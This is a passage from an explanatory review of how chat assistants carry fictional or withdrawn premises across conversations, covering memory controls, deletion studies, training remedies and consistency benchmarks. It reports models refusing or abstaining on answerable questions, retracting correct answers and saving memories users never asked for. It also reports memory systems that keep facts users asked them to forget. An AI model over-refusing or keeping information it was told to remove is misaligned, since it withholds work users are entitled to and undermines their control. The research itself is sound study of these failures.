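The companies revise these controls often, so the table dates them. The ChatGPT column follows OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and the Claude column follows Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The Gemini column draws on Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, and *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*.

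| Control | ChatGPT (October 2026) | Claude (November 2026) | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and edit memories | A summary that the user can correct, or an older list of separate memories | A list of topics that the user can open, edit or delete | A list of saved information that the user can edit or delete (August 2026) |
| Stop using past chats | A switch for chat history, separate from saved memories | One switch for memory and another for searching past chats | A switch for past chats, on by default (August 2025) |
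| Keep one chat out of memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or memory turned off for that chat | Temporary Chat (August 2025) |
| Delete a chat | May leave a saved memory made from it | Leaves memories made from it | Also deletes documents made in the chat and its activity record (March 2026) |

If the coffee user worries about her story, she will probably delete the chat, but the last row shows why that may not help. In ChatGPT and Claude, the note can remain after the chat that would have explained it is deleted. In the older version of Claude, which a small number of organizations still use, deleting a conversation also removes it from Claude's summary of the user.

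If a user deletes only the note, ChatGPT can still draw on the story through chat history, and Claude can still find it by searching past chats. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to check files and connected apps. Google gave similar advice in March 2026 about information Gemini had learned from a connected app. Users have to delete the chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini can find the information in either place. A novelist who follows this advice also loses the chapters in the deleted chats.

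ChatGPT also has a button labelled "Don't mention this again". It makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but deletes nothing, so a suppressed note might still affect an answer without appearing in it. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happens.

Projects, which group related chats, can keep a story separate while preserving its text. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats inside the project can't use chats outside it, and outside chats can't use the project's. Claude's projects are less separate by default. Anthropic says Claude saves new memories to the project but can also use them in chats elsewhere, unless the user turns off "Use account memory". A novelist who keeps her invented laws in a Claude project might therefore see them affect Claude's answer to an ordinary legal question.

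ChatGPT's locked chats may suit a long story better. A locked chat can use the regular memory, but its new messages don't personalize other chats until the user permanently unlocks it. In Claude, a user can turn memory off for one chat and keep the text, but Claude can still find that text by searching from other chats. She has to turn memory off before the first message, when she may not know that a joke about coffee will become a long story.

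Users can also get a fresh answer to a sincere question by asking it in a temporary chat. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create memories, but they can read existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" at the start. If the coffee user checked the customs rules in a personalized temporary chat, ChatGPT could still read the note about the ban. An unpersonalized chat would hide the note, along with any true memory about her beans.

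The companies keep temporary chats after they end, for 30 days by default for Claude (Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*) and for up to 72 hours for Gemini (PhoneArena's *Gemini update adds private Temporary Chats and smarter personalization*, 2025). This matters for privacy but should not cause carryover, since the assistants don't use them in later chats.

### Most memories arrive without a request

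People can delete a memory only if they suspect it exists. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 users. The participants, mostly from the United States and Europe, used their right under EU data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them.

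Users had asked for only 84 of these memories, or 4 percent. ChatGPT had created the rest without being asked, as OpenAI's rules allow. The researchers found the requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they may have missed some indirect ones, but probably too few to change the overall finding. Only 25 participants had made any requests.

Dash and colleagues also checked how closely the memories followed what users wrote. On average, about 84 percent of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's history, which they describe as 84 percent of memories being directly grounded in the user's text. The share fell to 47 percent when they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it. The fuller history also included earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could count as support for a later one.

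In a second check, GPT-4o rated 77 percent of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Some memories were rated too low because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others did go beyond what users had said. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

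Two of the researchers' examples look like fiction or simulation. One user wrote about a political model, and ChatGPT saved "User has reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model." Without the words "in their model", the note would be alarming. Another user asked for a more interesting occupation than travel writer and photographer, apparently for a fictional character. ChatGPT saved the person's new job at a sustainable fashion brand without noting that the person was invented. The user's message hadn't suggested that job, so ChatGPT had probably stored its own idea.

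These are single examples, and Dash and colleagues didn't count how often fiction entered memory. Their measures couldn't detect it, because they test whether a note matches the text, not whether the user meant it. For example, a note that the EU has banned coffee could receive the top rating, since all its words would come from the coffee chat.

The audit covers ChatGPT's separate saved memories. OpenAI now also offers a version that continually updates a broader summary, and the audit's results may not apply to that version.

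### Asking a memory system to forget

All three companies let users delete stored information by hand. A user can also type a request such as "forget what I said about the coffee ban" and leave the software to work out what to delete, but almost no such requests succeeded in a test that Xie and colleagues published in October 2026.

It is hard to measure forgetting because a system that never stored a fact looks as if it has forgotten it perfectly. The researchers therefore made two versions of each simulated dialogue. In one, the user states a fact and later asks the assistant to forget it. In the other, small talk of similar length replaces the request, and everything else is the same. Later, in a new session, the researchers put the same question to the system after each version. The correct reply is that the information is unavailable after the first and the fact itself after the second.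 The score for question $i$ is:

$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i \wedge c_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the system answers correctly after the request, and $c_i$ is 1 if it passes the matching question in the version without the request. The result is 1 only when both are 1, so a system gets no credit for forgetting information it couldn't recall in the first place.

They paired the questions about unrelated facts and the extraction tricks in the same way. The table gives percentages for systems running on GPT-5.6 Luna. "Full history" means the model read the whole dialogue and had no separate memory.

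| System | Recalled the fact when nobody asked to forget it | Forgot it on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 |
| Naive RAG | 75.9 | 14.7 | 67.3 | 12.9 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 88.0 | 18.0 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 | 16.1 | 82.7 | 18.7 |

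The best of these systems, LangMem running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed two of the 135 requests in full. Each request has about 12 questions on average, and one wrong answer fails the whole request, so a system that answered each question correctly 80 percent of the time, independently, would pass only about 7 percent of requests.

The separate columns are more useful, but their results are also poor. In most of the memory systems, the request never changed what was already stored. Naive RAG, which saves every turn and retrieves the most similar ones, saved the request as another turn. SimpleMem writes notes from each stretch of dialogue once and never edits them. Mem0 can update its notes, but when it failed, it usually repeated the fact it was asked to delete word for word.

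LangMem had the opposite problem. It deleted facts that nobody had mentioned in a request, including a user's street address. Poor storage explains part of its low score for keeping facts, since it recalled only half of them even when nobody asked it to forget anything. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the full history, it often refused questions it should have answered. It failed 81 of the questions about unrelated facts, and answered 66 of those with a blanket "I don't have that information."

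Asking a system to replace a fact with a new value worked much better than asking it to erase one. With GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, every system gave the new value at least 61.9 percent of the time. The old value usually remained in storage, where the extraction tricks could reach it. That is a serious failure if the fact is a leaked address, but the coffee user needs only a correct answer about her luggage. She may do better to write "The EU has not banned coffee; that was a story" than to ask the assistant to forget the ban. This is a guess, because Xie and colleagues tested replacements only for personal facts, such as a changed habit.

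The systems tested did not include the built-in memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the test used typed requests, not delete buttons. With a button, the system doesn't have to work out which note the user means, but the button still removes only the copy she can see.

### Copies that survive deletion

In the Paris conversation that Ohrimenko published in September 2026, the first two messages name the city, and messages 4 and 8 still reveal it after those two are removed. The fact can persist even when the model reads only the five latest messages, because when it writes message 8, it can no longer see the user's statement but can still see message 4.

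Microsoft's Copilot had a similar gap between saved memories and chat history. Ohrimenko removed a fact from the saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it, but Copilot referred to it again because it was still in the chat history.

Ohrimenko's software, DeLLM, also deletes any reply based on a deleted message. To limit the loss, it gives the model only the few earlier messages most similar to the current one and records which messages the model received for each reply. In the Paris conversation, deleting message 1 then also removes messages 2, 4 and 8 but leaves message 6, which the model wrote without receiving any of the deleted messages.

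In a test with 100 invented people, a model using DeLLM correctly answered 2.5 percent of questions about the deleted facts, almost the same as a model with no memory. A model that kept the whole conversation and was only asked to remove the facts still answered 96 to 98.5 percent correctly. This model and the one using DeLLM both kept nearly all the other facts. On a smaller set, deleting every message that resembled the unwanted fact worked as well as DeLLM only when the standard of resemblance was so loose that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8 percent.

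The test facts were short and separate, so they were easy to delete selectively. A story is harder because each new paragraph depends on the previous ones, so deleting the coffee ban still deletes the entire story. That is fine for a user who is finished with the story, but not for one who wants to keep it out of her travel plans and return to it next week.

Memory systems widen the problem because they write notes from many turns, then write further notes from those notes. In *Forget the Lineage* (November 2026), Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane measured how far a strict deletion rule would reach. They replayed long conversations to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After each session, the model read three earlier memories and wrote a summary and up to eight facts. It produced 967 memories from 2,795 turns.

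Their rule treats a memory as derived from everything the model could read when writing it. On average, each memory was derived from 167 turns, directly or through older summaries. Under this rule, deleting a random 1 percent of turns also erased 74.8 percent of the memories, and deleting 5 percent erased 99 percent.

Most of the erased memories probably contained no trace of the deleted turns, since the strict rule removes anything that might contain one. But a looser rule misses real copies. The researchers planted 35 invented secrets, such as door codes, and the model copied 14 of them exactly into its memories. Deleting only the user's turn left information about 22 of the 35 recoverable. Linking each memory to only the three most similar items the model had read reduced this to 3 and erased 56 stored items, compared with 526 under the strict rule.

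The reach of the strict rule follows roughly from a simple formula:

$$\text{share of memories that survive} \approx (1-p)^f$$

Here $p$ is the share of turns that users delete and $f$ is the number of turns behind a memory. With $p$ at 1 percent, a memory that rests on 167 turns has about a 19 percent chance of surviving, while one that rests on 4 turns has a 96 percent chance. (The measured survival rate was 25 percent, partly because some memories rested on far fewer turns than the average.)

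Ameur and colleagues' remedy was therefore to have the model write memories from only four turns at a time, without reading earlier ones. On the same two conversations, the loss after deleting 1 percent of turns fell from 64.4 to 3.9 percent. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave almost the same result on ten conversations, 73.0 compared with 3.8 percent. The short windows also produced better answers. The researchers measured word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100:

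| How Qwen2.5-7B wrote its memories | Before deletion | After deleting 1% of turns | After rewriting the lost memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions and earlier memories | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Four turns at a time | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

The short windows could cause trouble for fiction, though nobody has tested this. If the coffee user asks for a news story and requests the minister's quote several turns later, a model that reads only four turns may miss that the quote is fictional and could save it as news. Deletion would be easy and precise, but the system might create more notes that need deleting.

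The test with planted secrets is also stricter than preventing carryover requires. The researchers imagined an attacker who steals every file, and counted old text in backups and deleted database rows as a leak. This leftover text affects an answer only if the assistant reads it. The copies that matter for the Paris question are the summaries and facts that the system retrieves for later chats.

### Whether users find the note

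There is little evidence about whether the controls reduce carryover. No published study appears to have measured how often users open their memory settings or delete a note because it caused a bad answer. The 4 percent of memories that users requested doesn't show how often they review the list, since people can read it without asking ChatGPT to save anything. It does suggest that many people have notes they never expected.

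The user may find the note more easily than she comes to suspect it exists. In Dash and colleagues' sample, the 65 people with saved memories had about 32 each, few enough to read in a few minutes. The coffee user would probably notice the word "ban" if she read her list. But she would first have to doubt the travel advice, and "leave your coffee at home" sounds like ordinary caution about customs. If the model only suggests checking the current restrictions, she has even less reason to look.

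Showing sources under an answer might help. ChatGPT can list a saved memory or past chat that contributed to a reply, and lets the user correct or delete it from there. Claude links to past chats it finds by searching, and Google said in July 2026 that Gemini would try to reference what it used from connected sources. A link labelled "worried about the EU coffee ban" would probably be enough for the traveller to see the mistake and delete it. But OpenAI warns that its list may not show everything that shaped a reply, and no one seems to have tested whether users open the links or draw the right conclusion from them.

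Review works least well for mistaken claims. In an example from Bensal and colleagues, a user believes that a knee normally bends to 115 degrees. She would find nothing wrong with a note recording that belief, though she could spot a premise from a story because she knows it is false. The assistant has to correct her mistake before a delete button can help her.

It is also unknown whether deleting a note in a commercial assistant returns its answers to the clean baseline. Researchers could plant a note from a story in many test accounts, ask the Paris question, delete the note through the product's settings and ask again. They would also need a second group of accounts in which they delete the original chat as well. The best available evidence comes from Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, in which turning memory off altogether substantially reduced agreement with users' beliefs. However, turning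 memory off is more like using an unpersonalized chat than deleting one note.

An assistant could also ask for a review when it saves the note, while the user still remembers the story. Claude already does this for sensitive topics such as health or religion. If a user allows it to remember them, a notice appears above the message box whenever it saves one. With a similar notice, the coffee user would see "Saved: worried about the EU coffee ban" while she was still asking for funnier headlines. But if ChatGPT had shown a notice for every memory in Dash and colleagues' data, people would have seen about one for every 11 messages in the conversations where it saved anything, and many would probably have stopped reading them.

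## Training on conversations that contain wrong or withdrawn premises

Deleting a saved note helps only users who suspect that the note exists. Developers can instead train the model to let old premises affect its answers less, which requires nothing from the user and no extra software during the chat. Researchers have trained models on conversations that contain the model's own premature guesses, planted wrong answers, requests with missing information, and false answers that the model should take back. None of these studies used stories or suppositions.

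### Learning from a clean version of the same request

Laban and colleagues found that models do much worse when a user gives the instructions in pieces. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, trained models to close this gap. They want a model to answer a conversation as it would answer one message containing the same information:

$$\pi(y \mid h) \approx \pi(y \mid c)$$

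Here $h$ is the conversation, $c$ is the single message (the clean prompt), and $\pi(y \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the model outputs the answer $y$ given either one.

Their method is canonical-context on-policy distillation (CCOPD). In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. The teacher is usually larger, but in CCOPD the student and teacher start as copies of the same model and receive different inputs.

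In one training problem, Ben plans to swim 30 laps a day for 10 days but strains his leg after 3 days and has to stop. The question is how many laps he finished, and the answer is 90.

1. A simulated user asks the question first and then supplies the facts one message at a time. The model replies after each message, and might answer 300 before it learns about the leg.
2. After the last fact, the student reads the whole conversation, including its own early replies, and writes a final answer.
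3. The teacher, whose weights never change, reads the original problem in one message. It doesn't write an answer. At each token of the student's answer, it computes how likely it would have found every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from text it generated itself. If it only copied finished answers, it would never practice recovering from a sentence that started badly.

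The quantity that training reduces is:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid c, \hat{y}_{<t})\bigr), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_0$ is the teacher, $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the part of the student's answer before token $t$, and $T$ is the set of tokens in the final answer. As an invented example, suppose the student gives "300" a probability of 0.6 and "90" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence is then about 1.68, mainly because the student gives a high probability to an answer that the teacher gives almost none. Swapping the two models in the formula would reduce it to 0.81. The swapped version also did worse in the experiments, scoring 79.0 percent on math compared with 82.5 percent.

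Training excludes the student's earlier replies. The teacher has already seen the whole problem, so matching it mid-conversation would teach the student to guess facts the user hadn't given yet.

Minimizing this objective is close to pushing the hysteresis gap to zero, because it compares the answer after a conversation with the answer at a clean baseline. Lin and colleagues prove that if the divergence over the whole answer is at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of any particular answer differs from its clean value by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 would keep the probability of every wrong answer within 0.1 of its clean value. But the clean value comes from the model before training, and the training loss is an average per token, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a small gap.

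### Results on problems given in pieces

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 math conversations, adjusting only about 0.5% as many parameters as the model contains. They then tested it on math and on five kinds of task it had not trained on: code, function calls, database queries, descriptions of tables, and summaries. They compared CCOPD with three other ways of training the same model. Supervised fine-tuning used the same conversations with model answers to copy, and GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning, rewarded correct final answers. OPSD, like CCOPD, is a form of on-policy distillation.

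| Training of Qwen3-8B | Math, whole problem in one message | Math, in pieces | All six tasks, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 65.9 | 41.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.3 | 65.9 | 49.3 |
| GRPO | 91.3 | 74.8 | 41.5 |
| OPSD | 86.0 | 56.2 | 42.6 |
| CCOPD | 90.2 | 82.5 | 55.1 |

CCOPD removed about two-thirds of the performance loss on math and left performance on complete problems unchanged. It gained 16.6 points on 103 math problems, with a 95 percent interval of 6.8 to 26.2, so it clearly helped, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain on summaries was too small to distinguish from chance. Results on other models were positive but uneven. Qwen3-4B gained 13.6 points over the six tasks but only 1.7 on math, which it was trained on.

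Editing the conversation worked nearly as well as training. When Lin and colleagues replaced the untrained model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements, its math score rose from 65.9 to 80.6 percent. But training lets the replies stay in the context, where later questions may need them. To check that the trained model could still use its earlier replies, they had the assistant pick a random number during the conversation and later asked for the sum of that number and the answer to the problem. The model scored 82.5 percent, the same as without the extra step. This was an easy test, because the user had explicitly asked the assistant to remember the number.

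An instruction to restate the current goal before each reply raised the untrained model's score from 65.9 to 72.8 percent but lowered the trained model's from 82.5 to 79.6 percent. The researchers suspect that when the model restates the goal incorrectly, it treats the mistake as another early commitment to follow.

### Histories with a planted wrong answer

Lin and colleagues also gave the models the complete problem with a wrong answer, usually the right answer plus one. In one version, the assistant appeared to have already solved the problem and reported the wrong number. In the other, the user's message included the number as a hint from "a previous verified calculation".

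| What the model read | Untrained | CCOPD |
|---|---|---|
| The complete problem | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| The problem and the assistant's wrong solution | 33.0 | 89.3 |
| The problem and the user's wrong hint | 63.1 | 88.3 |

The training conversations contained premature replies from the model but no planted hints from a user, so the model's resistance to hints goes beyond what it was trained on. But while a model can check a wrong sum by redoing the problem, it can't work out EU customs rules from a conversation. Shnaidman's models recovered least on MMLU-Pro, where many questions depend on knowledge. The researchers also didn't test a correct hint, which a model should be willing to use.

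As Lin and colleagues trained it, CCOPD might remove the wrong text after a user asks for a story about a coffee ban. It treats the user's messages as evidence and the assistant's early replies as possible contamination. The model might therefore discount the customs officers and emptied suitcases it wrote, but the user's request would still count as evidence.

### Reinforcement learning with planted errors

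In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer or fails to correct one that the assistant gave earlier. They report that performance fell by a relative 38 percent on math and 40 percent on coding, averaged over GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On spatial math problems, after the assistant's wrong answers, GPT-4.1 fell from 45.6 to 16.6 percent, while Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 84.6 to 79.3 percent. The coding problems were ones that each model had failed on its first try, so the 40 percent figure applies to hard problems and not to coding in general.

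Their remedy builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts questions that have known answers and a program rewards the correct attempts. They added wrong answers to the training prompts, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply, and rewarded the model for answering correctly. They trained three small models this way, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions, four of which came from sources not used in training.

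The improvement they report, 43 percent after the assistant's errors and 60 percent after the user's, is relative to the same models after ordinary reinforcement learning without planted errors. Simple averages of the published scores reproduce the 60 percent but give about 38 percent for the assistant's errors:

| Wrong answer in the context | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With planted errors |
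|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | not given | not given |
| Three times from the assistant | 37.5 | 40.9 | 56.4 |
| Once from the user | 33.1 | 32.6 | 52.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning barely helped, so most of the gain came from the planted errors. With wrong answers in the context, the trained models scored close to what the untrained models scored without them. This doesn't prove full recovery, because training also made the models better at these kinds of test. Much of the damage remained on MMLU-Pro, which the models had not trained on. Gemma-2-2B scored 28.4 percent before training with no wrong answer in the context, and 17.0 percent after training with planted errors with the assistant's wrong answers in the context.

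One of Gemma's results also suggests that it may have learned to simply reject planted answers. After training, it scored 14.1 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions with four options when nothing was planted, but 33.8 percent when the assistant had given the same wrong answer three times. A model that rejected the planted option and guessed among the other three would score about 33 percent. The two Qwen models didn't show this pattern, so it may be a coincidence. Still, training that includes only wrong suggestions rewards a model for treating every suggestion as wrong. Such a model would contradict users who are right, and might argue with the premise of a story.

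Nam and colleagues also acknowledge that the training did little to help a model correct its own mistakes over several attempts. Their method teaches a model to keep an ability despite a bad context, which they distinguish from solving a problem the model has already failed.

### Rewarding the model for holding back

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, train a model not to guess early, so that it has no wrong guess to carry over. The researchers reward the model for a correct final answer when the conversation supplies everything needed, and for ending its reply with an abstention when they withhold part of the problem. A program detects abstentions by looking for the word "Abstain".

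Their method, RLAAR, is a training curriculum that gets harder in stages. The model starts with complete problems, then receives problems split into two pieces, and moves on to three, four and five pieces whenever its recent rewards reach 80 percent of the level it set on complete problems. The model's own replies stay in the conversation during training, so an early guess can lower a later reward.

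The main measure is accuracy when the problem arrives in pieces, divided by accuracy when all the pieces arrive in one message. For Qwen3-8B, this ratio rose from 62.6 to 75.1 percent, averaged over math, code, database and function-calling tasks. The share of incomplete problems that the model correctly identified as not yet answerable rose from 33.5 to 73.4 percent. Copying the conversations of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised that share only to 49.0 percent and did not change the ratio.

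Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too much. The researchers varied the share of training conversations with missing information, using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

| Share of training conversations with missing information | Accuracy in pieces, relative to one message | Abstained when information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| None | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10 percent | 71.9 | 68.4 |
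| 20 percent | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30 percent | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40 percent | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50 percent | 27.4 | 92.8 |

At 50 percent, the model recognizes nearly every incomplete problem, but it also abstains on problems it could have solved. Li and colleagues explain that abstaining is easier to learn than solving problems, so the model starts to abstain on every request. At 10 percent, the setting they chose, the damage seems small. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on complete problems given in one message averaged 80.9 percent before training and 81.4 percent after. The main results don't include how often the trained model abstains when it has all the information it needs, which would measure the damage more directly.

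A hypothetical premise, such as the EU banning coffee, always lacks evidence, so a model that had learned to abstain too readily might over-correct by declining to say what a ban would do to Italian cafés. The model is also rewarded only for abstaining, while methods that train models to ask clarifying questions reward them for obtaining the missing information.

### Taking back a false answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied a narrower skill they call retraction, in which a model acknowledges, without being asked, that the answer it just gave is wrong. For example, a model could retract after answering "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City, since it can correctly say where she was born when asked separately.

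The researchers collected many such answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and let the models continue writing. The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26 percent on one set of questions and 15 percent on another, and the other two models retracted at most 13 percent. A classifier on the activations, similar to the one Lampinen and colleagues used, predicted retraction much better than it predicted whether the answer was true. When the researchers shifted the activations in the direction the classifier associates with false statements, the models retracted over 70 percent of all their answers. The models therefore seem to let a false answer stand because, at that moment, they represent it as true.

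Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama on answers followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", and it quickly learned to retract its mistakes. On new questions of the same kinds, it retracted 85 percent of its wrong answers in one set and 90 percent in the other.

It also retracted more correct answers. On the first set, the share of retractions that were justified fell from 90 to 78 percent. About half of the answers in that set were correct, so these figures imply that the share of correct answers the model retracted rose from about 3 to about 24 percent. On the second set, that share rose from about 4 to 10 percent. A user who gets a correct answer about coffee and is then told it is wrong is no better off than one who gets the story's answer.

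The effect of this training on fiction is unknown. A model that has learned to flag its own false statements might interrupt a fictional news story to correct a false sentence such as "customs officers confiscated 40 kilos of espresso". The training set would need examples of false sentences that the model should leave alone.

### What training data for stories would need

CCOPD's procedure could suit fiction if the developers chose different clean prompts. Lin and colleagues give the teacher everything the user said. After the coffee story, the teacher could instead read only what is relevant to the latest message. The same conversation could then end in several ways, each with its own clean prompt:

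| Last message | What the teacher would read | What the student should learn |
|---|---|---|
| "I fly to Paris tomorrow, may I pack coffee?" | The question and her remark about the Brazilian beans | Answer from the real rules and keep her real plans in mind |
| "One more paragraph of the story, please," sent after the packing answer | The story and her request for it, without the packing exchange | Keep the ban in force |
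| "Wait, is any of that true?" | The story, marked as invented, and the question | Separate the invented parts from the true ones |
| "If the ban were real, could I bring decaf?" | The ban as a supposition, and the question | Reason from the ban without asserting it |

Each row prevents a shortcut that the others would allow. A model trained only on the first kind of ending could score perfectly by ignoring every story, and one trained only on the second could learn never to leave the story. The abstention experiment suggests that the proportions matter too, since a model can learn the easier behavior and apply it everywhere.

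The data would also need stories that happen to match the facts. Suppose the user is flying from Brazil and her comic story has officers seizing a sausage. The EU bars travellers from most non-EU countries from bringing in meat, so the correct answer to a later question about sausages agrees with the story. Without such cases, a model could learn to answer the opposite of whatever the fiction said, much as Gemma may have learned to reject the planted option. Examples of users making mistaken claims would likewise need to be balanced with examples of users who are right.

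The stories should vary in how plausible the premise is and in whether the model speaks as a named character or in its own voice, because Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that both affect carryover. Layout should also vary, since some of the models Zhang tested leaked hidden information when the format changed. Some final messages would be ambiguous, and people would have to decide whether the model should answer or ask a clarifying question.

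Lin and colleagues made their conversations by cutting complete problems into pieces. For later work, they propose collecting conversations that failed in real use and having people write and check a clean prompt for each. For stories, this would mean finding chats in which a user stepped out of the fiction but the model answered from inside it. Such chats are hard to find by searching, because the user may never have noticed the mistake.

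A teacher copied from the model has the same gaps in knowledge, so it can't correct them. For questions of fact, such as the customs rules, the developers would have to check the teacher's answers or give it a reliable source.

The stories are also a risk as training text. Penman's model mostly failed to identify claims as fictional after training on documents that labelled them untrue. CCOPD calculates its loss only on the final answer, so a story earlier in the conversation would serve only as context. The exception is examples that continue the story, where the final answer is itself fiction. The teacher in those examples is the original model reading the same premise, which should keep the changes small, but developers would still have to ask the trained model about coffee in a fresh chat to confirm that it hadn't come to believe in the ban.

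## Whether the remedies leave wanted hypotheticals intact

Most experiments on carryover would miss over-correction, but a few measure both kinds of error. Pulipaka and colleagues tested useful memories alongside harmful ones, Park and colleagues measured the cost of deleting a turn that contains an update, and Ta and colleagues penalized unnecessary questions. But none tested whether a model can still work inside a supposition. Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer because they measure how well a model stays inside a frame.

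### Conversations set in a past year

*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen, 2026) tests whether models keep to a year that the user mentions only once. For example, if a user asks who was prime minister of the UK in 2012 and then asks who the deputy was, the second question is still about 2012. A model that names today's deputy has drifted to the present. The year frames the second question, although it is not a false premise.

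The ChronoScope benchmark has about 1.47 million short chains of questions. Software generated them from Wikidata, a public database that records when many of its facts held. In some chains the year stays the same, while in others the user changes it or moves on to a related person or place. Each model answered in three settings: with the earlier questions and their correct answers, with the earlier questions and its own answers, and with only the current question.

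Drift is the share of follow-up questions on which the model gives the present-day answer, counting only questions where that answer differs from the historical one. The table gives drift as a percentage for three of the nine models.

| Model | Measure | Correct earlier answers | Its own earlier answers | Current question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | Correct | 44.1 | 29.4 | 19.2 |
| ChatGPT-4 | Drift | 16.3 | 21.5 | 29.2 |
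| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | 38.4 | 22.5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drift | 19.7 | 25.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 30.6 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Drift | 4.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The last column shows the effect of removing context when the user wants to keep the hypothetical. Deleting the history more than halved ChatGPT-4's accuracy and nearly doubled its drift. Some of that loss is unrelated to the year, because deletion also removes the name that "they" or "it" refers to.

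Qwen had low drift but still performed poorly. Without the history, it got only one follow-up in eight right, and its wrong answers rarely matched the present-day facts. A drift rate is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy rate.

Atri and colleagues didn't compare any remedies. They instructed every model to keep the established time period unless the user changed it, so the drift occurred despite that instruction, and we can't tell how much worse it would have been without it. They suggest tracking the time period explicitly, which would be a kind of premise record, and training models to keep to it.

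The benchmark also has some flaws. In one chain, the first question is which organization a man worked for in 2022, and the second is "Which organization was it a member of?" The expected answer concerns the man, though most readers would take "it" to mean the organization. Many questions are about obscure people and villages, so a model may not know the answer for any year. None of the three settings restates the year in every follow-up, which would have helped separate forgetting the year from not knowing the fact. The breakdowns also disagree. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the last question of two-question chains is 48.1 percent in one and 19 percent in another. Because of these problems, the direction of the results is more believable than the exact values.

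### What-if questions

ChronoScope excludes hypotheticals and storytelling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested hypotheticals directly in *The Illusion of What If*, using WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions from sites such as Quora and xkcd's *What If*. One example is "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" The set has 113 questions on science and technology, 79 on history and society, and 28 that mix the two.

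Such questions have no single right answer, so the researchers scored the reasoning. GPT-5.4 first broke each answer into claims and the links between them. One score is the share of cause-and-effect links that the answer itself clearly supports. The other comes from criteria written for each question, including whether the answer stays with the premise. The overall score is the average of the two.

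They then labelled the faults in the weak answers, those with an overall score below 60. Premise drift means the answer departs from the what-if condition, for instance by assuming that people in the world without smartphones still order taxis through an app. A causal gap means a step in the reasoning is missing or unsupported. An answer can have both faults. The last column gives the same models' scores on IfQA, an older test with short answers to questions that contain a counterfactual premise.

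| Model | Overall score | Weak answers with premise drift | Weak answers with a causal gap | IfQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.62 | 14.5% | 49.3% | 92.57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.11 | 30.3% | 60.6% | 91.86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.33 | 38.8% | 61.9% | 90.00% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.12 | 35.5% | 70.3% | 90.43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.26 | 38.8% | 59.9% | 93.00% |
| GLM-5.1 | 51.99 | 38.6% | 66.5% | 89.71% |

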